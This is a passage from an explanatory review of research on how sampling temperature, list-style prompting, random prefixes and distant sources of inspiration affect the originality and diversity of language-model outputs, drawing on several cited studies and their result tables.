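More importantly, they judged novelty by comparing each story with the one produced by greedy decoding. A high rating means that a story differs from what the model writes by default, so even a clichéd story could earn one. The measure is therefore closer to diversity than to novelty in Boden's historical sense, and one would expect added randomness to produce at least a weak rise in it.

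In *LLM Discussion*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored single ideas instead. They used the Alternative Uses Test, a standard creativity test that asks for creative uses of an everyday object such as a fork, and varied the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 0 to 2. A language model scored the answers for originality and elaboration. As the temperature rose, the answers became more diverse in wording, but their creativity scores barely changed, and originality fell in some cases. At 1.6 and above, the output included nonsense such as unrecognizable symbols.

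Originality didn't drop as the temperature approached zero, as it should have if random sampling supplied the novelty. This suggests that GPT-3.5's most probable answers were already about as original as its sampled ones. The evidence is limited, though, because a model judged originality, and its scores correlated only moderately with the average human scores in this study (a Kendall's tau of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order). The five-point scale could also easily hide small differences.

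A flat result could also mean that GPT-3.5 had no better answers to give, or that the judge never gave higher scores. The main experiment in the same study is evidence against both. At a fixed temperature of 1, Lu and colleagues gave four copies of the model different roles, such as futurist and environmentalist, and had them build on each other's suggestions. Average originality rose from 3.47 to 4.44 out of 5 according to the model judge, and from 2.50 to 3.84 according to people. The answers were also almost twice as long, but length correlated only weakly with originality scores. So the model could give more original answers, and it did so when its instructions changed but not when the temperature was raised.

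### Originality and quality in one score

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, could compare outputs with the training data because they used OLMo and Pythia, two families of models whose training data is public and searchable. Most commercial models don't allow this check.

Padmakumar and colleagues measure originality as the share of n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) in an output that never occur in the training data. They chose runs of four, five and six because nearly all shorter runs occur in the data and nearly all longer ones don't. Merrill, Smith and Elazar had already applied this kind of count to Pythia in 2024, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models*.

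A string of random words would get a near-perfect score on originality alone, so they added a score for quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each output from 1 to 5 with a checklist for the task, and the researchers rescaled the grade to run from 0 to 1. A story ending, for example, earned points for relevance, coherence, consistency with the plot, grammar and a logical conclusion. With originality $o$ and quality $q$, the novelty of an output is their harmonic mean:

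$$N = \frac{2\,o\,q}{o + q}$$

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two values. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a novelty of only 0.18. A perfectly recited poem gets zero, as does fluent nonsense that the judge gives the lowest grade.

The models had three tasks: ending a simple children's story, writing one line of poetry to order, and solving a household problem with an odd set of objects, such as cleaning up broken glass with a kitchen spatula, a single rubber glove and a dustpan with a broken handle. For the temperature test, the base version of OLMo-7B, trained only to continue text, answered 250 prompts per task at each of five temperatures. The table shows the average scores, with originality measured on runs of five. Novelty was calculated for each output and then averaged, so the novelty figures can't be calculated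 exactly from the other two columns.

| Temperature | Stories: originality | quality | novelty | Poetry: originality | quality | novelty | Tool use: originality | quality | novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.743 | 0.403 | 0.355 | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.502 | 0.409 | 0.394 |
| 0.75 | 0.321 | 0.786 | 0.437 | 0.352 | 0.368 | 0.176 | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.477 | 0.413 | 0.394 | 0.258 | 0.520 | 0.458 | 0.434 |
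| 1.5 | 0.478 | 0.564 | 0.459 | 0.493 | 0.358 | 0.330 | 0.601 | 0.373 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.284 | 0.302 | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.697 | 0.287 | 0.370 |

In all three tasks, novelty rises with temperature at first and then falls. The reason is clearest in the stories, where raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 almost doubles the share of unseen five-word runs but cuts quality by more than half. The best temperature is about 1 for stories, about 1.5 for poetry, and between 0.75 and 1 for tool use. If originality is measured on four-word runs instead, the best of the five settings rises to 1.5 for stories and 2 for poetry. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature for each task.

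They attribute the initial rise to greater originality. That fits the stories better than the other two tasks. In tool use, originality hardly changed between temperatures of 0.5 and 1 (0.502 to 0.520), while quality improved from 0.409 to 0.458. In poetry, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.75 left originality the same and raised quality by more than half. So part of the apparent gain in novelty from randomness is a gain in quality. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, which may be why quality was lower there.

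Above a temperature of 1, every gain in originality came with a loss of quality. Post-training, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions, raised both originality and quality. Padmakumar and colleagues tested this by running OLMo-7B-Instruct, the post-trained version of the same model, at a temperature of 1.

| Task | Base model, temperature 1 | Base model, best temperature | Post-trained model, temperature 1 |
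|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.547 |
| Poetry | 0.258 | 0.330 | 0.594 |
| Tool use | 0.434 | 0.435 | 0.560 |

The advantage was largest in poetry, where the prompts are short instructions much like those used in post-training. Some of the advantage therefore comes from simply being able to do the task. A base model has to work out from five examples that it should write a line ending in a particular word, and it often fails. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

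Model size also affected novelty, but more in some tasks than others. From the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to the 7-billion one, novelty rose from 0.312 to 0.434 in tool use, nearly all of it through better quality, but only from 0.255 to 0.258 in poetry. The study's 2026 ICLR conference version, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds a 32-billion-parameter model and the newer OLMo-2 family. It finds that scale and post-training reliably raise novelty by improving quality, while a better base model of the same size raises it by improving originality. Changing the prompt, such as by asking for novelty outright, had a much smaller effect. This result seems to conflict with the success of role-playing in *LLM Discussion*, but the two studies used different prompts, tasks and measures of originality.

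### New wording or new ideas?

An unseen five-word sequence is weak evidence of a new idea. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that an n-gram can be absent from the training data and still closely paraphrase something in it. Renaming an old method produces many unseen n-grams, so the "resonance graph" that Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced to an earlier paper could still score as novel. A new idea written in stock phrases could get a low score.

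A count of unseen n-grams ignores whether the text makes sense, so in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues later had 26 expert writers read passages closely and mark how novel and how sensible they were. The quality score in Padmakumar and colleagues' measure partly addresses this problem, but it depends on a model judge whose grades correlated with human grades at 0.53 to 0.62. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, a 2026 paper, addresses paraphrase instead, by searching the training data for passages with a similar meaning. Repeating the temperature test with that method would help show how much of the extra originality at high temperatures is only wording.

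My guess would be a large part, if one thinks about where temperature acts.

Temperature changes the odds at every token, and a typical text has many more places where the phrasing could vary than where the idea could. In the cactus backpack example, a less likely token could replace "condense" with "harvest" and create several unseen n-grams without changing the invention. An unlikely token changes the idea only if it is sampled at one of the few points that determine the text's direction, such as whether the spines collect water or keep thieves away.

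Even at a temperature of 0.5, where sampling strongly favors the top-ranked tokens, between 30 and 50 percent of the five-word runs OLMo-7B wrote were absent from the training data. The test didn't include greedy decoding, so it doesn't show how much unseen text the model would write with no randomness. Still, this result and the flat originality scores in the Alternative Uses Test are evidence against the view that novelty depends on a high temperature.

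### Reasoning models and fixed settings

Llama 2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and OLMo-7B are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may give unsuitable tokens less probability, which could allow a higher temperature before quality falls. None of the three is a reasoning model, the kind that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and none of the three experiments asked for research ideas. The size of the effect for reasoning models and for research ideas is therefore an open question.

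Odd tokens could do either more or less harm in reasoning models than in models that give short answers. A longer text has more chances to go wrong. If each token has a 0.01 percent chance of derailing the text for good, 97 percent of 300-token answers stay intact, but only 37 percent of 10,000-token chains of thought do. However, a long chain also gives the model room to correct a mistake, or to try an unusual approach and drop it, so an odd token early on may do less harm than in a short answer. The calculation above assumes that derailed text never recovers, which is least realistic for reasoning models.

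Outside researchers can't settle how temperature affects novelty in some leading models, because the providers have restricted the setting. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they use Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. The previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, rejects any temperature or top-p value other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many providers' models. The change goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists all three settings as removed for that model.

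OpenAI sets similar limits on temperature. A user in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. Some later GPT-5 models accept other values, but only with reasoning switched off.

Sampling is still random when the temperature is fixed at 1, but researchers can't compare the model's answers at different temperatures. They can still do this with open-weight models, which they can run themselves. With fixed-temperature models, they have to add randomness through the prompt, for example with a random prefix.

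## Why do repeated samples repeat ideas, and does it help to add randomness earlier?

The ideation system that Si and colleagues built in 2024 generated about 4,000 candidate ideas per topic with one model, but only about 200 of them were distinct. The ideas repeated even though each request included randomly chosen papers, the titles of the earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat them.

To count duplicates, Si and colleagues turned each idea into an embedding with a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They then computed the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings $u$ and $v$:

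$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, a threshold they chose by reading sample pairs. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and their running total leveled off.

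A plateau like this suggests that most of the probability lies on a small number of ideas. If the model had 10,000 equally likely ideas on a topic, 4,000 independent draws should give about 3,300 different ones. With only 200 equally likely ideas, the first 1,000 draws would find nearly all of them and the next 3,000 would add almost nothing. Real probabilities are uneven, so the model could probably produce other ideas too, but repeated sampling would reach them slowly.

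The counting rule may also have made the total too low. It compares a late idea with thousands of earlier ones and rejects it after a single false match. If two different ideas had a one in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.8, and the comparisons were independent, the 3,000th idea would have a 95 percent chance of at least one false match. The real error is probably much smaller, because most of the earlier ideas resembled each other and the comparisons were therefore not independent. But the figure of 200 still depends on the threshold, so it isn't an exact count of the ideas the model could produce.

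### Many wordings, one idea

Sampling can produce a different text every time without producing a different idea. Suppose a product description has 20 places where either of two words would work equally well. These choices allow $2^{20}$ texts, about a million, that all describe the same product.

Information theory measures randomness in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. As long as a reader can tell from the text which idea it expresses, the total splits into two parts:

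$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{idea}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{idea})$$

The second part is the randomness left in the wording once the idea is fixed. In the example, the 20 word choices contribute 20 bits. If the model picks one idea 95 percent of the time and another the rest of the time, the choice of idea contributes only 0.29 bits. There is then a 60 percent chance that ten samples will all express the same idea in different words.

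In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. One story has a note on the fridge, another has no note, and in the third she has left a bookmark between pages 107 and 108.

### How alike are the answers?

The best-known measurement of this homogeneity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The paper used 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and collected 50 responses to each request from each model, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For 79 percent of the model and request combinations, the 50 responses had an average similarity above 0.8.

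Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. Combining several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

A different sampling rule helped only a little. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p, which drops tokens whose probability is far below that of the top token. Fewer pairs scored above 0.9, but 61 percent were still above 0.8.

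Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity score even when their ideas differ. Responses to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, are therefore a poor baseline for judging these numbers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead examined pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on the method used to decide which ideas were different.

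So a score of 0.8 doesn't prove that two responses share an idea. Some of the effect remains, though, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that unrelated responses are only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 responses, and in 90.2 percent of responses from 43 of the models in the original study. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures are at the high end.

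Nobody knows how often people would choose a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a model that learned from human writing may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few responses from paid online participants to find out, but dropped them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

They also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective number of embedding dimensions that the responses spread over from 13.8 to 44.8. Among responses that the labeling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and that increase could be due to chance. Here too, much of the added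 variety may be in the wording.

### Why training narrows the answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate model outputs during post-training. In a common method, raters compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. If raters like familiar text for its own sake, the reward $r$ for a response $y$ has two main parts:

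$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$$

Here $q(y)$ is the response's true quality, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability the base model assigns to it after the same prompt, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. A positive $\alpha$ means raters favor the more typical of two equally good responses.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

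The training maximizes reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the new model close to the base model. The best solution to that problem multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Putting in the reward above gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma} \, e^{q(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. For example, if three such backpack ideas have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so that $\gamma = 3$, then cubing the probabilities and rescaling gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The training has turned a mild preference for the first idea into a strong one, even though nobody thought it was better.

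If a single token decided between the ideas, a temperature of one third would have the same effect. But raising the temperature would not simply reverse the training. Under the formula, training sharpens the choice between whole responses, while a higher temperature flattens the choice of every token, including those that keep the text coherent.

Preference ratings can't be the whole cause, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B, scoring diversity as 100 percent minus the average similarity between responses. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary prompting, the model scored 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from example answers, and 10.8 percent after training on preferences. The preference stage nearly halved the remaining diversity, but about 70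 percent of the total loss came before it. Raters' preference for typical text doesn't explain that earlier drop unless the example answers already reflected similar tastes.

The chat format may also contribute to repetition. Chat models receive each message inside a fixed template with special markers, and *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that these markers made answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. But models don't always lose variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the data they should imitate, and that fine-tuning on examples can raise or lower diversity toward the right level.

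### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, the method that gives Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper its title, changes only the prompt:

1. The user asks for five responses in one go, each with its probability, instead of a single response.
2. In one version, the prompt also requires every response to have a probability below a limit such as 0.10, which pushes the model toward less typical answers.
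3. The user repeats the request until there are enough responses, or draws one from the list.

The idea is that a model with narrowed preferences still gives its most typical answer, but when it is asked for a distribution, the most typical answer is a varied list. For the prompt "Without a goodbye", this method gave stories about a friend who emails to announce a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

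In tests on poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting. It also gave a better balance of diversity and quality across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, and choosing a suitable temperature improved that balance further.

People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The table includes a request for a list without probabilities.

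| Task | One response per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced almost all of the improvement. For stories it produced hardly any, which suggests that asking for probabilities helps there. Later tests found less benefit from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or slightly worse. In *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), plain lists also beat Verbalized Sampling in many cases, after the researchers tuned the list length and collected up to 512 responses per request.

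Asking for a list of ideas helps avoid repetition because the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. If a list of different jokes already includes one about a tired barista, another would be a poor continuation. Even greedy decoding can therefore give five different ideas in one list, but running the same prompt again would produce an identical list.

### Planning before the first token

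Sampling may also have trouble with ideas because some texts require the writer to decide something before writing the first word. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes up the riddle has to think of "sneakers" before writing the question, because that word is the only link between spies and shoes.

The sibling task from the first section has the same structure. The model has to write two children before the parent they share, but the easiest approach is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children.

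Suppose there are 100 parents with 10 children each. A model that plans the parent first needs to know only which children belong to which parent, and there are

$$100 \times 10 = 1{,}000$$

such links. A model that doesn't plan has to pick the second child by looking at the first, so it needs to learn which children go together. That takes about

$$100 \times 10^2 = 10{,}000$$

pairs, or 9,000 if we leave out pairing a child with itself. With 50 children per parent, the figures would be 5,000 links and 250,000 pairs. The gap grows with the number of children because every new child adds one link to a parent but many links to siblings.

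Ordinary training pushes a model toward the harder route. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. By the time it predicts the parent, it has already seen both children, so it only has to name the parent they share. Once it learns this shortcut, which happens early, predicting the parent no longer trains it to plan. The argument is about how much data the model needs, not what it can eventually learn, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to shrink with more data.

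They tested the argument by also training models to predict all the tokens of an answer at once, without seeing the correct earlier ones. This removes the shortcut. For Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, it raised the score from the first section's formula, which they call algorithmic creativity, almost fivefold on the sibling task and on a related one about triangles. When the conventionally trained models failed, they mostly repeated training examples rather than writing nonsense.

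These results make it harder to say what sampling a token determines. If the parent isn't already determined when a model samples the first child, that random choice effectively determines the parent, and the model then has to find a sibling that fits. The same could happen when a model writes a riddle or a research proposal, but the experiments don't show how often.

### Random prefixes

Nagarajan and colleagues added randomness before the first token of the answer by putting a meaningless string, which they call a seed, in front of every training example. They paired the strings with the examples arbitrarily, so a string contained no information about the answer that followed. At test time they gave the model new strings.

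Under greedy decoding, a batch of 1,000 outputs with no prefix contains at most one distinct answer, so its score can't exceed 0.001. Scores were far higher with random prefixes, because the model turned different strings into different answers.

Longer prefixes worked better. In several settings, models with prefixes scored at least as well as models that used only temperature sampling. Gemma scored close to zero with temperature sampling alone because it kept giving the same few answers. The prefixes helped by making the outputs more varied. They did little to stop the model from copying its training data, whereas predicting several tokens at once reduced copying.

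Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why arbitrary prefixes have this effect. One speculative explanation is that a prefix lets the model commit to a single idea at the start. Without a prefix, the model has to average over many possible ideas when it computes the probabilities for each next token. Another explanation, also speculative, is that a prefix helps the model coordinate several choices that have to fit together.

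The result also has practical limits, because the tasks are tiny compared with real writing and the models need special training with prefixes. On the sibling and triangle tasks, the advantage of prefixes for the smaller model, an 86-million-parameter GPT-2, depended on top-k sampling. Top-k left only 50 candidates at each step, fewer than the task's vocabulary, so temperature sampling couldn't reach many of the valid answers. This explains GPT-2's gap on those two tasks but not Gemma's, because the researchers ran Gemma without top-k.

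Some later work uses random strings with ordinary models. In *Moir* (2026), OLMo-2-7B-Instruct wrote text without any request, and more than 52 percent of its outputs began with the same template marker, the one that opens the assistant's turn. Placing one random token in front reduced the share of the most common first token to 0.66 percent. This is a large change in how the texts begin, but it doesn't show how many different ideas they contain.

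*String Seed of Thought* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model a random string and tells it to base random choices on that string, with no special training. In Geng and colleagues' tests on chat requests, such a prompt needed almost 38 times as many responses as their own method to reach the same variety. Without special training, a model apparently makes poor use of a meaningless string, perhaps because the string is no more related to one idea than to another.

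### Random words while the model writes

Luo, King and colleagues, in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, use random words that do have a meaning. Their method, recoding-decoding, is for people who want to look through many options, such as research topics or wedding dresses. It repeats four steps for every sentence:

1. The software draws one of the 2,000 most common English nouns and puts a phrase such as "Related to FOOD" before the request.
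2. It draws the first three letters of one of 5,000 common words and adds them to the end of the text so far.
3. The model completes the sentence from those letters.
4. The software keeps the sentence, drops the phrase with the noun, and starts again.

When the request is for a world history book topic, "food" and the letters "Pas" can lead to pasta and the Silk Road, while "sky" and "Tib" can lead to Tibetan sky burials. The letters sometimes cause spelling and grammar errors, which a last step corrects.

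The letters matter because the first word of an answer often determines its subject. When Luo and colleagues asked Llama 2 for book topics on eighteenth-century world history, the most probable first tokens, including "The" and "Political", led to topics about Europe. Tokens ranked between 300th and 2,000th included "Asia", "African" and "Russian". After starting with one of these, the model could continue with its most probable tokens and still write a sensible topic. Top-k sampling with 50 candidates would have excluded these first tokens, and a high temperature could have produced them only by making every later word more random too.

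Going so far down the list can produce irrelevant topics. One token that Luo and colleagues mention, "Second", led to the Second Sino-Japanese War. That war began in 1937, so it's a poor topic for a book on the eighteenth century, though they present it as relevant.

Recoding-decoding produced far more varied answers than ordinary decoding. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 a thousand times for five interesting battlefields. With ordinary decoding, the model named only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, compared with 1,307 from all over the world with recoding-decoding. In another test, 250 ideas formed 35 groups with ordinary decoding and 244 with recoding-decoding. Across 50 brainstorming topics, recoding-decoding covered nearly all the groups of ideas that ordinary decoding found, while ordinary decoding covered only about 30 to 40 percent of those that recoding-decoding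 found.

Luo and colleagues also tried ordinary decoding with the same grammar correction at a temperature of 1.6, the best setting in their tests. It produced fewer distinct ideas than recoding-decoding on the history topic for which they plot the results. They then compared five answers to each of 100 requests from a public test of variety. All five answers were distinct for 95 percent of requests with recoding-decoding, 85 percent with Verbalized Sampling, 82 percent when people answered, and 15 percent with ordinary decoding.

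All of these figures measure diversity, not novelty. A list of 1,307 real battlefields contains nothing new, even if it surprises the reader. The method also has no fact-checking step, because Luo and colleagues found that a model asked to correct facts tends to bring back conventional answers. A model judge gave high scores for relevance (0.98 out of 1 for the battlefields), but nobody measured whether the book topics would make good books.

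Randomness alone may not have produced the gain. The noun "food" makes the response less predictable, but it also gives the model a subject to connect with world history. The noun and the letters each worked alone, though the combination worked best. The letters alone are closer to pure noise, but even three letters favor some subjects over others.

### Rolling dice for ideas

Geng and colleagues go further and make the random choices outside the model. Their method, Gacha Decoding, has the model list the decisions that will shape its answer. For a story about a dog, these could be the setting, the dog's role and the narrator. The model lists several options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the second decision that fit the first choice, and so on. Finally, the model writes an answer that fits all the choices.

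Geng and colleagues compared randomness in the ideas with randomness in the tokens by running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with their method and with ordinary sampling at several temperatures. They used top-k to exclude most unsuitable tokens. The Vendi scores below estimate how many effectively different responses a set contains. Responses counted only if their quality was at least close to the average for ordinary sampling.

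| Method | Chat | Fiction | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| Temperature 3, top 10 tokens | 3.28 | 3.07 | 4.66 |
| Temperature 5, top 20 tokens | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |
| Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.44 | 9.23 |

The point at which randomness enters matters, as well as the amount. At a temperature of 5, the choice of tokens is extremely random, yet usable chat answers were less varied than at a temperature of 1, and almost no stories were good enough to count. Gacha Decoding may need far less randomness. If a model makes five decisions with ten options each, about 17 random bits are enough to select one of 100,000 plans. The 20 word choices in the earlier example use 20 bits, but they only select one of a million ways to describe the same product.

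When Claude Opus 4.8 picked "at random" from its own lists instead of using a random number generator, its score on chat fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because it kept choosing options near the middle of the list. Random token sampling, however, was largely unnecessary. With greedy decoding on three open-weight models, Gacha Decoding kept most of its variety and often beat other methods that used temperature sampling.

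This result is mixed for the two explanations of novelty. The model needed chance to get from one idea to another, as the first explanation predicts. But it had already listed the options before the random number generator picked one, so chance selected ideas rather than creating them. Models that followed instructions better gained more variety from Gacha Decoding. In tests on Qwen 3.5 models of several sizes, the more capable ones tended to give less varied chat answers under ordinary sampling but more varied ones with Gacha Decoding.

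Geng and colleagues report that their method, Gacha Decoding, finds "novel modes", meaning kinds of answers that none of the other methods produced. When asked for a horror story about an apartment in Singapore, Claude wrote several in the second person with Gacha Decoding, but only third-person stories with the other methods. Human authors have written second-person horror for decades, so these stories are novel only relative to the model's other outputs.

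## Do models have more original ideas when given material from a distant field?

The random nouns in Luo and colleagues' method may have helped partly by giving the model something to write about. Researchers test this effect by changing what a model reads before it answers. If models get new ideas by connecting distant fields, distant material should make their ideas more original, and well-chosen material should help more than random material.

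### Ten products and 26 sources

The experiment by Liu and colleagues that produced the cactus backpack is especially useful here because people, rather than models, judged the ideas. They chose ten everyday products, including a car, a sofa and a chef's knife. Their 26 sources of inspiration were those ten products plus 16 other things, such as an octopus, a hospital, a tornado and a sandwich. From the 250 possible pairs of a product and a different source, they drew 100 at random.

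They recruited 140 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two tasks. People who received a source described one of its properties and turned it into a feature of the product. The others saw only the product, named a need it didn't meet and proposed a feature to meet it. Each person wrote ten ideas. Seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did both tasks. The people and the models each produced 1,400 ideas.

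o3 then rewrote every idea as a product description of one or two sentences that left out the source and the need. The rewriting removed differences in style and length, but it also meant that one of the competitors edited everyone's entries. That probably did little harm, because the models came out in the same order in a pilot without rewriting. About ten of the 1,002 recruited raters scored each idea.

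A source raised people's average originality from 2.57 to 2.93 out of 5, but it didn't improve the models' scores overall. Liu and colleagues estimate that the effect on models was 0.48 points lower than the 0.36-point gain for people, which implies that models scored about 0.12 points lower with a source than without one. The models still scored higher than people on both tasks, although Llama 3.3 70B's lead over people was not significant when both had a source.

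Besides changing the source, however, the cross-domain task drops the requirement that an idea meet people's needs. One participant who was given the tornado, and had no problem to solve, proposed a smartphone that produces a wind strong enough to blow a person away. Raters gave that idea one of the highest originality scores in the experiment, close to 4.9. Some of the human gain may therefore come from dropping the practical requirement.

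The usefulness ratings fit this explanation. Among the most original tenth of ideas from each group, people's ideas were rated about as useful as the models' when both started from a need, but 0.81 points lower when both started from a source.

### Does a more distant source help?

Comparing different sources within the same task avoids this problem, because the instructions stay the same. To estimate semantic distance, Liu and colleagues took up to 50 sentences from the Wikipedia article on each concept and computed their embeddings. They summarized each article as a probability distribution over regions of the embedding space, and compared the two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with a standard measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

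$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_i P_i \log (P_i / M_i)$. The result is zero if the two articles cover the same regions in the same proportions, and it grows as they overlap less.

Both people and models had more original ideas when the product and its source of inspiration were more distant from each other, and the relationship was stronger for models. Pairs that worked well for people also tended to work well for models (a correlation of 0.44). When given an octopus as inspiration, o3 designed a car with small vacuum pads in a flexible skin so that it could park on a steep wall. When given a sofa as inspiration for sneakers, both people and models proposed softer cushioning.

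The sneaker example suggests another possible reason for the pattern. Many of the closest pairs probably joined two household products, and a sofa may have fewer surprising properties than an octopus. In that case, the kind of source would matter more than its distance from the product. Comparing the same source across several products would help separate the effect of distance from the effect of the source itself.

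Liu and colleagues then asked how distant a source has to be before a model has more original ideas with it than without it. They removed the closest pairs step by step and compared the remaining ideas with those from the user-need task. Across all seven models, the ideas with a source went from less original to about equally original, but not more. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models with the highest originality ratings, the ideas with a source did become more original than those without.

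| Pairs included | Gain in originality for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | p |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| More distant half | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| Most distant tenth | 0.24 | 0.024 |

The evidence for this gain is weaker than the table suggests. The most distant tenth contains only ten pairs, so the figure of 0.24 comes from about 20 ideas from the two models. Those ideas also count towards the result for the more distant half, so the two significant results are not independent. Trying several cut-offs raises the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 to more than 5 percent, even if there is no real gain. Choosing the two models with the best ratings also makes a gain more likely to appear, because a lucky score on the ideas with a source would have helped a model qualify.

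Even at face value, the largest gain for the two best models is smaller than the average gain for people. The raters were members of the public rather than engineers, and they strongly tended to give lower originality scores to ideas they rated as more feasible (a correlation of −0.74). They may have called some ideas original because those ideas seemed impossible to build.

### Do models already reach that far on their own?

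Liu and colleagues suggest that a source helps only when it leads to concepts that wouldn't have come up without it. People who try to improve a backpack tend to think about backpacks, so almost any source leads them to new concepts. A model has learned from far more text than anyone could read, so it may reach moderately distant concepts without help, and only a very distant source would then add anything.

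This explanation correctly predicts that close sources should do little for models. But it also predicts that the models with the broadest knowledge should benefit least, and the experiment found the reverse. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 gained from distant sources, while the seven models as a group did not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more training data alone would predict the opposite, and propose that these two models may also be better at using a source. The ratings give this some support, because they differed more between models with a source than without one.

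With that addition, though, the theory can explain almost any result. A model that gains from a source can be called good at using sources, and one that doesn't can be called either bad at using them or already able to reach that far. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure a model's reach separately. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues say they can't test this explanation because they saw only the finished ideas.

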